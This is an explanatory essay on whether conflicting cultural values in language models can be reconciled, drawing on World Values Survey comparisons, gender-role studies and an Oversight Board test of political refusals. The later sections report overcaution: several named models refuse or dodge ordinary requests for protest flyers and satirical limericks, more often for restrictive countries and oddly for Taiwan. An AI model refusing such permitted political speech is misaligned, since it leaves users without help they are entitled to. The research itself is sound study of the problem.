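# Can Conflicting Cultural Values in Language Models Be Reconciled by More Data or Better Engineering?

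## What would it mean to reconcile conflicting values in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies turn these programs into assistants that answer questions, and people in many countries use the same few. Some of their questions have the same answer everywhere, such as how many protons a carbon atom has. Societies disagree about others, such as whether blasphemy should be a crime, whether people may mock a king, and whether men make better leaders than women. Models may answer these questions or decline to, and their answers fit some societies' views better than others'. One view is that this mismatch is an engineering fault that more varied data and better training will fix. The opposing view is that people disagree about what a correct answer would be, and that engineering cannot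 settle this disagreement.

Suppose a user in Pakistan and a user in New Zealand each ask a model whether insulting a prophet should be a crime, and each agrees with the law at home. If they had asked what the law is, a well-informed model could satisfy both. The Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* reports that blasphemy can carry the death penalty in Pakistan, where at least 17 people received death sentences for it in 2019, though the state has never executed anyone on that charge. It also reports that New Zealand repealed its blasphemy law that year, after local media said nobody had enforced it since 1922.

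But both users asked what the law should be. A "yes" fails the New Zealander, and a "no" fails the Pakistani. A reply that sets out both positions and takes neither treats the question as open, when each user considers it settled. The Pakistani user does not think the honour of the Prophet is one consideration among several, and the New Zealander does not think prison for a remark about religion is a respectable option. The model could instead guess where each user lives and give the majority view there, but it would then contradict itself, and a Christian in Lahore would get the majority's answer whether she wanted it or not. The only option left is to decline or avoid the question, which gives neither user an answer.

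### How far people disagree

Pew Research Center found laws or policies against blasphemy in 79 of the 198 countries and territories it studied, or 40%. It defines blasphemy as speech or actions that show contempt for God or for people or objects that believers hold sacred. Such laws existed in 18 of the 20 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, 14 European countries and 12 countries in the Americas. Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) gives a higher figure of at least 89 countries, with 57% of the world's population. Humanists International, which campaigns for the rights of non-religious people, includes laws against "hurting religious sentiments" that work as blasphemy bans in practice, while Pew generally leaves out laws against defaming a religion or its followers, so the higher figure is not evidence that blasphemy laws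 are spreading.

Laws against insulting rulers are harder to count. A lèse-majesté law makes it a crime to insult a monarch, and some republics protect their presidents similarly. The closest global figure comes from UNESCO's *The "misuse" of the judicial system to attack freedom of expression* (2022), which reports that 160 states had not decriminalised defamation, but that category covers insults to anybody. *Insulting Speech in International Law* (Webb, Milo and Garciandia, 2024) adds that many countries with criminal defamation laws punish the offence more severely when the target is a public official or head of state.

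*Defamation and Insult Laws in the OSCE Region* (Griffen, 2017) found that 24 of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which stretches from North America to Central Asia, gave the head of state special protection. All 24 allowed prison as a punishment. Sweden's maximum was six years, three times its maximum for aggravated defamation of a private person. In Thailand, a critical remark about the royal family can bring three to 15 years in prison, according to OSAC's *Lèse Majesté*, a US State Department guide for travellers. England and Wales, also under a monarchy, protect the king's reputation no more than anyone else's. So these laws do not divide countries neatly into the West and the rest of the world, or into monarchies and republics.

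Legal limits on speech also change. *Princes and Prophets* (Herrenberg, 2022) notes that blasphemy bans ended in England in 2008, the Netherlands in 2014 and Ireland in 2020. In 2021 Belgium's Constitutional Court found an 1847 law on insulting the king incompatible with free expression because it protected the king's reputation more than other people's and met no pressing social need. A model whose training text ended in 2020 would get Belgian law wrong. Newer text would correct that error but would not settle whether the court was right.

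Laws are a poor guide to what a population thinks. A Pakistani court sentenced Asia Bibi, a Christian, to death for blasphemy. When the country's Supreme Court let her later acquittal stand, violent protests followed, with calls to execute her. The judges and the protesters were both Pakistani, so anyone who wants a model to give "the Pakistani view" has to say whose view that is.

The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries, asks respondents whether they agree that, on the whole, men make better political leaders than women do. Their answers give direct evidence of opinion, so there is no need to infer it from law. A small minority of respondents in Sweden agree, compared with a large majority in Egypt.

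### The World Values Survey as a yardstick

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981. Every few years, its national teams give the same questionnaire to a representative sample of adults in each participating country. The seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022. The questions cover religion, family, politics and morals. For example, respondents say whether they believe in hell, whether abortion is ever justifiable, and whether freedom matters more than security.

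The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped the world's cultures from these answers. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Ten questions yielded two axes, one of which runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country sits toward the traditional end if its people say that God is very important in their lives, that children should learn obedience and religious faith, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are very proud of their nation and that they want more respect for authority. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign petitions, acceptance of homosexuality and the priority people give to economic and physical security. Each question has a loading, a number for how closely its answers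 follow the axis. A country's point on the map is the average of its respondents' answers, weighted by these loadings. Sweden lies far toward the secular and self-expressive corner, and Egypt lies near the opposite one.

If a model answers the same ten questions, researchers can put it on the map too. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) did this for two sizes of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The ten questions don't include the one about male leaders or any about blasphemy or mocking kings, so two countries can be close together on the map and still disagree about all three. More often, researchers skip the map and compare answers question by question. Cultural alignment usually means how closely a model's answers match those of a given population.

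A little arithmetic shows what such a comparison can and cannot achieve. One common measure of the distance between a population's answers P and a model's answers Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Johnson also uses:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers x, and the result is zero only when the two sets of proportions are identical. Suppose 80% of people in one country agree that men make better leaders, and 10% in another do. A model that agrees 80% of the time is at distance 0 from the first country and 1.15 from the second (with natural logarithms). The total distance is smallest when the model agrees 45% of the time, the average of the two, which leaves distances of 0.26 and 0.29. Interviewing ten times as many people would not reduce these distances, because it would only make the estimates of 80% and 10% more precise. In this example, the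 conflicting values look reconcilable only if the model is told which country it is answering for, because both distances can then fall to zero.

Some of the problems with using surveys to measure a model's values are technical. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that changing a question's style but not its meaning shifts a model's answers as much as telling the model to answer from a particular culture. Johnson found the same fragility in LaMDA, an earlier Google model, whose answers about family diverged when the question said "unimportant" instead of "important". Johnson proposes putting each WVS question in several paraphrases, recording the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, averaging the results and correcting for any general leaning toward particular answer words. Some reported gaps between a model and a country may therefore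 be noise that better questions would remove, rather than conflicts of values.

### How training supplies an answer

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage from the collection, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times. These adjustments aim to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, which is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong word.

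At this stage, "correct" means "what the author wrote next". Nearly all authors continued "The capital of France is" the same way. But the continuation of "Insulting the Prophet should be" depends on whether the passage came from a sermon in Lahore or a newspaper column in Wellington, and a good model learns both, along with the clues that tell them apart. When there are no clues, the model's prediction reflects how common each continuation is in the training data, which depends on who publishes a lot of text and which of it the developer kept.

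Post-training is the later stages of training, in which examples, human or machine ratings and written rules shape how the model answers. People write answers for the model to imitate. Raters also compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good an answer is. The scores then guide further training of the assistant. Some developers also write down principles and have a model judge draft answers against them. At this stage, "correct" means the answer that a rater preferred or that a rule favours. In arithmetic, anyone can check a rater's choice independently, but the prophet question has no agreed independent check, so the model learns the preference of whoever supplied the examples, ratings or rules.

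Raters may differ in how they use a rating scale or in their actual judgments. Oh and colleagues describe research in which Chinese and Japanese respondents chose the middle of a satisfaction scale where Americans readily gave high marks. If that habit carries over to ratings of model answers, it distorts the scores, but a statistician who knows about it can adjust for it without losing anyone's opinion. They also describe a study in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech, even though they all worked in English. Rescaling the scores can't remove that disagreement. A reward model has to turn such judgments into a single score, and Oh and colleagues argue that ordinary measures of accuracy make the problem worse because they assume one correct answer and penalize every legitimate variation.

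A model's answers depend on its training, but also on the developer's standing instructions and on automatic filters that act while it is answering, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and mentioned lèse-majesté laws, though the request came from an internet address in Australia. The Board could not determine what caused such differences between countries. It lists training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, alone or together, and warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable. Faults are therefore hard to tell from disagreements, because a gap in the data and a company's policy can produce the same response.

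### Four aims

People who want models to "reconcile" cultural values can mean at least four different things by it, and they are not equally hard.

The most modest aim is for a model to describe accurately what people in each culture believe. Asked about blasphemy in Pakistan, it would explain the law, how much public support it has, and the views of those who oppose it. This requires text and survey data from many places, including those where people publish little, and tests with checkable answers. The work is bigger than it looks because tasks that aren't labelled as cultural can still require cultural knowledge. Oh and colleagues cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test of general ability, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. They also mention that Korean office workers often open an email to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather. Still, this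 aim doesn't require anyone to compromise, since our two users could accept the same description of Pakistani opinion.

Another aim is steerability, which is how well a model can answer from a stated cultural or moral point of view. If the Pakistani user asks for the case for the law as a devout supporter would make it, the model should produce an argument that such a supporter would recognise. Besides knowledge, the model needs training that lets it set aside its usual manner, and somebody must name the viewpoint precisely enough. "Answer as an American" is too vague. A chatbot that discusses gun control in terms of individual liberty is taking a mainly American position, as Oh and colleagues observe, but many Americans put public safety ahead of liberty in that debate. Somebody must also make value judgements about whether the model will write in favour of executing blasphemers, and about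 whether the user, the company or the government picks the viewpoint.

Most people who ask a model a question don't name a viewpoint, so they get its default answer, the one it gives when nothing in the request indicates a country, religion or point of view. Reconciliation can therefore also mean finding one default that everyone can accept, even if not everyone agrees with it. Users might accept a reply they dislike if they thought the process behind it was fair, just as the loser of a fair election accepts the result. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for designing models to serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set. The term covers both steerable models and attempts at a fair default.

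International human rights law is perhaps the most promising source for such a default, and the Oversight Board judges models by it. Most of the world's states are parties to the main treaty, so a model that followed it would apply rules those states have accepted. But the parties still disagree with one another. Pakistan and New Zealand have both joined the treaty, yet their blasphemy laws are very different. Griffen notes that the UN committee that interprets the treaty has expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws, but 24 of the states in Griffen's study still had laws protecting their heads of state.

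The last and most ambitious aim is to find the right answer, whether or not people accept it. Part of this is factual research. Humanists International says that laws against hurting religious feelings are often meant to curb communal violence, and a capable model might help determine whether they do. Some supporters of these laws would change their minds if the laws turned out to provoke mobs. Others think the insult is wrong in itself, so evidence about riots is irrelevant to their objection. To answer them, a model would need a standard of moral correctness that does more than restate one side's premises, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. The right answer might also be unpopular, so a model that found it could still fail to provide a default that everyone accepts.

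### The technical and the structural claim

A conflict between values is technical if it shrinks as data or methods improve, without overruling anyone's values. It is structural if it would remain even in a model that knew every culture perfectly, because people disagree about which answer is correct. Both kinds exist, but people disagree about which accounts for most of the problems, especially those with a model's default answers.

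The technical claim is that most apparent conflicts of values come from ignorance and bad measurement: too little text from some societies, raters from too few places, and survey questions whose answers change with the wording. If so, adding good data from poorly represented countries should make a model's answers, including its defaults, more acceptable there without making them less acceptable elsewhere. It would count against the claim if a model accurately described opinion in both Pakistan and New Zealand and argued for each view well enough to satisfy those who hold it, but still, in version after version, gave a default answer that one of the two populations rejected.

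The structural claim predicts that errors of knowledge will fall and steerability will rise, while complaints about the default continue and each revision that pleases one population loses some approval in another. The model stuck at 45% in the invented example above illustrates this pattern. The claim would be seriously weakened if developers found a reply to the prophet question that most people in both countries judged acceptable without changing their opinions about the law, and if developers could do the same for questions about kings and male leadership. It would also be weakened if users objected to default answers mostly because of factual mistakes, and stopped objecting once those mistakes were corrected.

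Agreement among models is weak evidence for either claim. Several companies may train on much the same English text and hire similar raters, so their models agree because they all resemble one population. Closing a gap this way overrides somebody's values, which the definition of a technical problem rules out. A better test is to ask one model what most Pakistanis think about punishing insults to a prophet, what most New Zealanders think, and whether such insults should be a crime. If it gets either country's opinion wrong, there is a technical problem to fix before anyone draws conclusions about values. If it gets both right and people in the two countries still disagree about its answer on the law, better information about either country will not end the disagreement.

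## Whose values do models express, for example on gender roles?

To find out whose values a model's default answers fit, researchers ask it a survey question without mentioning a country. They either repeat the question many times or read off the probability the model gives each option, then compare the resulting proportions with those of real populations. For example, the WVS item on male political leaders lets respondents strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no middle option, according to EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California, San Diego.

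### A worked example

*World Values Survey* (2023), in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), lists the raw counts for Egypt in 2018 and Germany in 2017 and 2018. Of the 1,173 Egyptians who chose one of the four options, 83% agreed or strongly agreed, compared with only 8% of the 1,492 respondents in Germany who chose one. The 80% and 10% in the invented example above are close to these real figures.

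That example used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a population strongly disagrees, a model that always disagrees scores as badly as one that always strongly agrees. Many researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, credit a 2023 study of American opinion by Santurkar and colleagues with bringing it into this field. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is

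d(P, Q) = [ |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(N−1) − F_Q(N−1)| ] / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, here four, and F(k) is the share of answers that fall in the first k options. The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers are identical, and 1 if everyone in one group strongly agrees and everyone in the other strongly disagrees.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model disagrees in 30 runs out of 100 and strongly disagrees in the other 70. Counting from "strongly agree", the cumulative shares are 1.3%, 8.2% and 53.0% for Germany, and 0%, 0% and 30% for the model. The three gaps average 10.8 percentage points, so the distance is 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.65 for Egypt. The table also includes the United States, from IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), and Malaysia, also from IHSN.

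| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Distance from the assumed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 46.6% | 36.4% | 13.6% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| Malaysia | 20.7% | 37.5% | 31.4% | 10.4% | 0.46 |
| United States | 3.5% | 12.3% | 51.3% | 32.9% | 0.19 |
| Germany | 1.3% | 7.0% | 44.7% | 47.1% | 0.11 |

The model is much nearer to Germany than to Egypt. If it answered "disagree" every time, its distance from Egypt would fall to 0.44, and its nearest neighbour would become the United States, at 0.17, with Germany at 0.19. The model would still be on the same side of the question. So a claim that a model leans away from Egyptian opinion can be solid even when a claim that it "answers like a German" depends on how strongly it disagrees.

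### Where default answers fall

Durmus and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA. According to *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate people, GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys, including one on whether men make better business executives than women. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) cites Durmus and colleagues among the evidence that models fall back on Western reference points even when a prompt asks for something else.

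In 2024, Tao and colleagues put the cultural map's ten questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models and compared the answers with those of 107 countries. The models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them small, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all landed in the self-expressive half. Their positions varied much more on the other axis, where four of the ten fell on the traditional side. The newer results are therefore stronger evidence of a shared leaning toward self-expression than of a general resemblance to Protestant Europe.

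Models match Egyptian opinion poorly in this literature. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who compared seven models with World Values Survey data from 64 countries. The models matched opinion best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, used 68 other WVS questions, including several on gender roles, which the map leaves out. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of Qwen2.5. GPT and Gemini rejected traditional gender roles fairly consistently. Qwen's answer on male political leaders seemed to conflict with its answer on male business executives. DeepSeek's answer on whether children suffer when their mother works seemed to conflict with its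 answer on whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work. Qwen's pair is harder to explain as a considered view than DeepSeek's, which need not be a contradiction, since someone may think that children do fine either way and that running a home is just as fulfilling as paid work.

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) had models choose between pieces of advice instead of stating opinions. Its 2,182 dilemmas cover family, work, education and other parts of everyday life. A typical problem of this kind is how a family should share its responsibilities, which people might settle by merit, age or equality between the sexes. Each dilemma came with ten one-sentence answers, one for each cultural region in GLOBE, a research project on values in 62 societies. The answers carried no regional labels, and Rahman and Salam rotated their order so that no region gained from its place in the list.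 A model without preferences would choose each region's answer about 10% of the time.

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, with shares ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Germanic Europe followed with 12.4%, then Sub-Saharan Africa with 11.5% and the English-speaking countries with 11.3%. The Middle East and North Africa got 5.8% and Eastern Europe 5.6%. Sub-Saharan Africa came third and Eastern Europe last, so the ranking doesn't simply divide Western from non-Western regions.

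The models rarely cited gender equality when explaining their choices, so their Nordic preference is weak evidence that they support it. Gender equality appears in 5.7% of their explanations according to the body of the paper, and in under 3% according to its abstract. An OpenAI model wrote all ten answers to each dilemma, and human reviewers then checked that they were reasonable and distinct. If the OpenAI model wrote the Nordic answers in the measured, consensus-seeking tone that companies train into assistants, the tested models may have chosen those answers for their tone rather than their values.

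### Makers and languages

If these leanings came from the home countries of the companies that build the models, Chinese and American models should differ in predictable ways. Buyl and colleagues defend a version of this idea in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). They prompted models in six languages. According to *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), they found that the models' ideology varied with both the region where the maker is based and the language of the prompt.

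The country where a model was made is a poor guide to the everyday values it expresses. The four Chinese models on the cultural map are in the same half as the American ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer WVS questions as 63 different types of people, and none did best on its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was further from Chinese respondents (0.436 on the scale above) than any of the three was from any other country's respondents. In CCD-Bench, models from the same developer resembled one another, but all 17 favoured the same region. A company can evidently influence a model's values without passing on those of its country, although criticism of that country's leaders may be an exception.

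Amayuelas and colleagues tested how much a model's developer and the language used each affect the views it expresses. They used 11 models from nine developers, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the "for" passages from the "against" ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. If neutral meant the same thing in every language, the neutral passages would fall at the same point in each.

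Of the variation that followed any pattern, 62% involved the language and only 12% involved the model. The models also shifted in similar ways, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh's results with a correlation of 0.61. But patterned variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between prompts within a single combination of model, language and topic, so one passage is weak evidence of a model's values.

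No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, neutral passages leaned furthest in favour in Arabic and furthest against in Japanese. On AI regulation, Japanese leaned further in favour than any other language, and Arabic leaned slightly against. On gender equality, Russian was the most favourable (+0.47 from the average language) and Hindi the least (−0.57). Arabic (+0.30) was slightly above English (+0.23). Each score is relative to the arguments for and against that the same model wrote in the same language. The Arabic arguments may take different positions from the English ones, so the scores don't show that models write more feminist prose in Arabic than in English.

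The languages do not group by the civilisations that the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed in 1996. The most similar pairs were Spanish and Russian, German and Portuguese, Hindi and Swahili, and Greek and Chinese. Amayuelas and colleagues also found no link with WVS answers from the countries where people speak each language on any of 11 topics, though 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

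Differences in how the prompts were translated may account for some of the gap between languages, though probably not all of it. A single model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated all the phrases in the prompts, and only once. Swapping one phrase for a near-synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other tests and notes that the size and even the direction of language effects vary with the questionnaire, so those tests don't settle the matter.

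### How much depends on the test

People's survey answers shift with the form of a question, and models' answers can shift even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So on an average question, a trivial change of format can matter more than a typical difference between countries. The gap between countries can be much larger on male leadership, where Egypt and Germany are 0.55 apart, nearly five times that standard deviation.

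Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent opinion. Earlier research had suggested that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare saving lives in pairs of countries. When they gave it four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option every time. The WVS item on leaders also lacks a neutral option. This matters less there, since anyone who thinks that sex makes no difference to leadership can accurately answer "disagree". But "disagree" covers both the view that women lead just as well and the view that they lead better, and the item gives a model no way to avoid taking a side.

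For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between rewordings, and compared this noise with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

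This is a serious objection to ranking models against one another, but a weaker one to the claim that models lean the same way as a group. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not with the differences between models and countries. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the differences between them would be tiny and the ratio huge, however far their answers were from Egypt's.

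Refusals also distort the results. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models missing from Nguyen and Ahmad's map, refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion however they worded the instructions. Averaging only the questions a model answers leaves out some of the most disputed ones. Refusals also vary with language. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024), in *CIVICS*, collected 699 statements on immigration, LGBTQI rights, surrogacy and similar topics from official and other authoritative sources in five languages. Native speakers chose the texts, which avoids much of the translation problem. Models refused more often when the statements were in English or in translation than in the original languages. However, most of the statements come from Western countries, and Pistilli and colleagues selected them with an emphasis on rights, so CIVICS is a limited test of how models treat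 socially conservative positions.

Disagreement within a country, like that between Pakistan's judges and protesters, affects the scores too. In Malaysia, 58% agreed that men make better political leaders and 42% disagreed. A model that always says "agree" is 0.24 from Malaysian opinion by the formula above, and one that always says "disagree" is 0.30 away, so two models that contradict each other score almost the same. Even in Egypt, 17% of those who gave an opinion rejected the statement. Sorting people by sex does not help much. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of about 46,000 men and 51,000 women worldwide and found all four models slightly closer to the women, though the difference was statistically clear only for GPT.

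### From survey answers to stories and advice

People usually ask an assistant to write something or help them decide, and seldom to rate a statement on a four-point scale. Its leanings may look different when it writes or advises than when it rates statements.

Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria whether men or women more often do each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question. The five general-purpose models' answers correlated well with local answers, at 0.81 on average. All eight models then wrote scripts and other media about a person in each role, in response to requests that didn't mention gender. The characters were male more often than the models' direct answers implied, a shift of 0.72 toward men on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).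 The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the request was in English and the character came from outside the United States.

A model can therefore describe a country's division of labour accurately and still fill its stories with men. It is less clear whether that amounts to a traditional view of gender. A script about a man caring for an elderly relative adds to the male shift, but it hardly supports the idea that care is women's work. Kazemi and colleagues also cite studies of Western settings in which models' stories contained more women than men on average.

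Argumentative writing is a more direct sign of which side a model helps. Amayuelas and colleagues had another model, from Google, judge whether the tested models put equal effort into each "for" passage and its "against" counterpart. Overall, 85.5% of the pairs passed, but on gender, immigration and climate change only 60% to 75% did. On these three topics, all 11 models gave better help to the side in favour, which on gender is the side supporting equality policies. No human graders checked these judgements, but judge models from two other developers agreed on which topics were worst and which side got better help.

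English text alone does not explain this leaning. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2021 with an early version of GPT-3, which had little post-training and had learned from text that was over 93% English. Asked to summarise a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir, the model produced dating advice that treated differences between the sexes as innate. This shows that a model trained mostly on English text can give very traditional answers, though a single example from an obsolete model can't show what changed.

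Advice is harder to judge than any of this. Suppose a father asks whether his daughter should take a job in another city or stay near her parents. A model may reject every traditional statement in the WVS and still say she should put her family first, or praise her independence in terms her parents find insulting. CCD-Bench comes closest to testing this, but the models it tests only choose among sentences that another model wrote. A better test would pose the same dilemma once about a son and once about a daughter, in several languages, and have people in each country read the replies.

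The evidence that the GPT and Gemini models reject traditional gender roles when asked directly is fairly strong, because their answers are consistent across related items and their unequal help with arguments points the same way. The evidence is weaker for Qwen and DeepSeek, whose survey answers conflict, and weaker still for what any model tells a family about housework or a career. The data don't show that a model holds the views of any particular country. Researchers could reduce much of this uncertainty by rotating the answer options and reading longer answers, but Egyptians and Germans would still disagree as much as before.

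## Why do models criticise some heads of state and not others?

People in Egypt and Germany risk little by telling an interviewer whether men make better political leaders. But in some countries a joke about the king can lead to prison, so fear affects what people publish about him. A model that refuses to mock the King of Thailand may have learned the respect that Thais feel for the monarchy or the effects of a law that punishes them for disrespect, and the refusal alone isn't enough to tell which.

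### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent the same seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results in July. The requests concerned ten countries and territories. The Board calls Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey restrictive because they have laws against criticising people in power and enforce them. It calls Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States permissive because they have no such laws or rarely use them.

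Two requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three required a yes or no answer on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument in favour of violence and a limerick that depicted or endorsed it. In each place the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution such as the House of Lords or the Chinese Communist Party, and the government as a whole. It sent every combination five times, 14,000 requests in total, and received 13,524 complete replies. The rest failed for technical reasons.

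The Board wrote its prompts in English and sent them from an Australian internet address, through the interfaces that other companies use to build products on these models. It switched off the extra content filters that the hosting services offer. A reply counted as a refusal if the model declined or dodged the task, for example by writing a flyer that praised the king or by giving equal arguments for yes and no. Automatic classifiers sorted the replies, and their labels matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a test sample.

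Models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places, and 34% of those about restrictive ones. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, partly because there are only ten places. The Board picked restrictive countries that are well known for policing speech, so the result may not hold for every country with a similar law.

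The other requests showed no such gap. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places, and refused the violent requests 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

Some refusals mentioned the law. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia and four of the five against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, nearly always mentioning criminal penalties and lèse-majesté. It wrote all five flyers against King Charles. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Saudi law when it refused a flyer against the Saudi government, and a response from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick noted that criticising leaders can be illegal in China.

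The refusals don't follow the law closely, though. Turkey is on the restrictive list, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against President Erdogan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five, and one refusal described a rule against targeting any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against each of President Trump and King Charles, so a rule covering every leader doesn't explain the Erdogan refusals.

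Taiwan is the oddest case. It has strong speech protections but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwanese targets, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 47.5% and 7.5%. (The Board's table on Taiwan also covers the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, but several of its rows contradict the Board's text and seem to be mislabelled.) A plausible guess is that the models learned to treat anything about Taiwan as delicate because so much writing about it concerns a territorial dispute. No Taiwanese law explains the refusals, and neither does sympathy for Beijing, since refusing to attack President Lai Ching-te protects a leader Beijing opposes.

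The Board's main worry is that models apply one country's restrictive laws to users in other countries. In its example, protesters in Brisbane get less help with flyers against the Chinese or Saudi government than with flyers against another government. That may well happen, but the test doesn't quite show it. The prompts never mentioned Australia, and the flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. A model that took this literally would treat the user as someone about to hand out flyers in Bangkok, for example, where doing so is dangerous. A prompt that set the protest in Brisbane would show whether models are being cautious about the user's safety or deferring to a foreign law.

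### Two models from one company

The Board's text gives refusal rates for eight of the ten models, with flyers and limericks counted together.

| Model | Company | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
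| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

The two Google models are the most informative pair. The same laws and terms of use apply to both, yet Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, while Gemini 3 Pro refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive countries. The difference must come from how Google built or tuned them, whether or not anyone there intended it. The two Claude models also differ, with Opus 4 refusing requests about permissive places other than Taiwan about six times as often as Sonnet 4 did.

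GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests, regardless of the kind of country they concerned. A developer can therefore treat all rulers alike in at least two ways, by making a model willing to help criticise any of them or equally reluctant to help criticise each of them. Models on the market already take each approach.

Refusals to give opinions look more like deliberate policy. Most models declined at about the same rate for every kind of country. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never declined. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI says it wants to maximise users' control. Gemini 3 Flash would write a flyer against any ruler on the list but usually wouldn't judge whether that ruler had done a good job, which makes sense if Google distinguishes a user's speech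 from the model's own.

### Refusing to criticise a ruler is not approving of him

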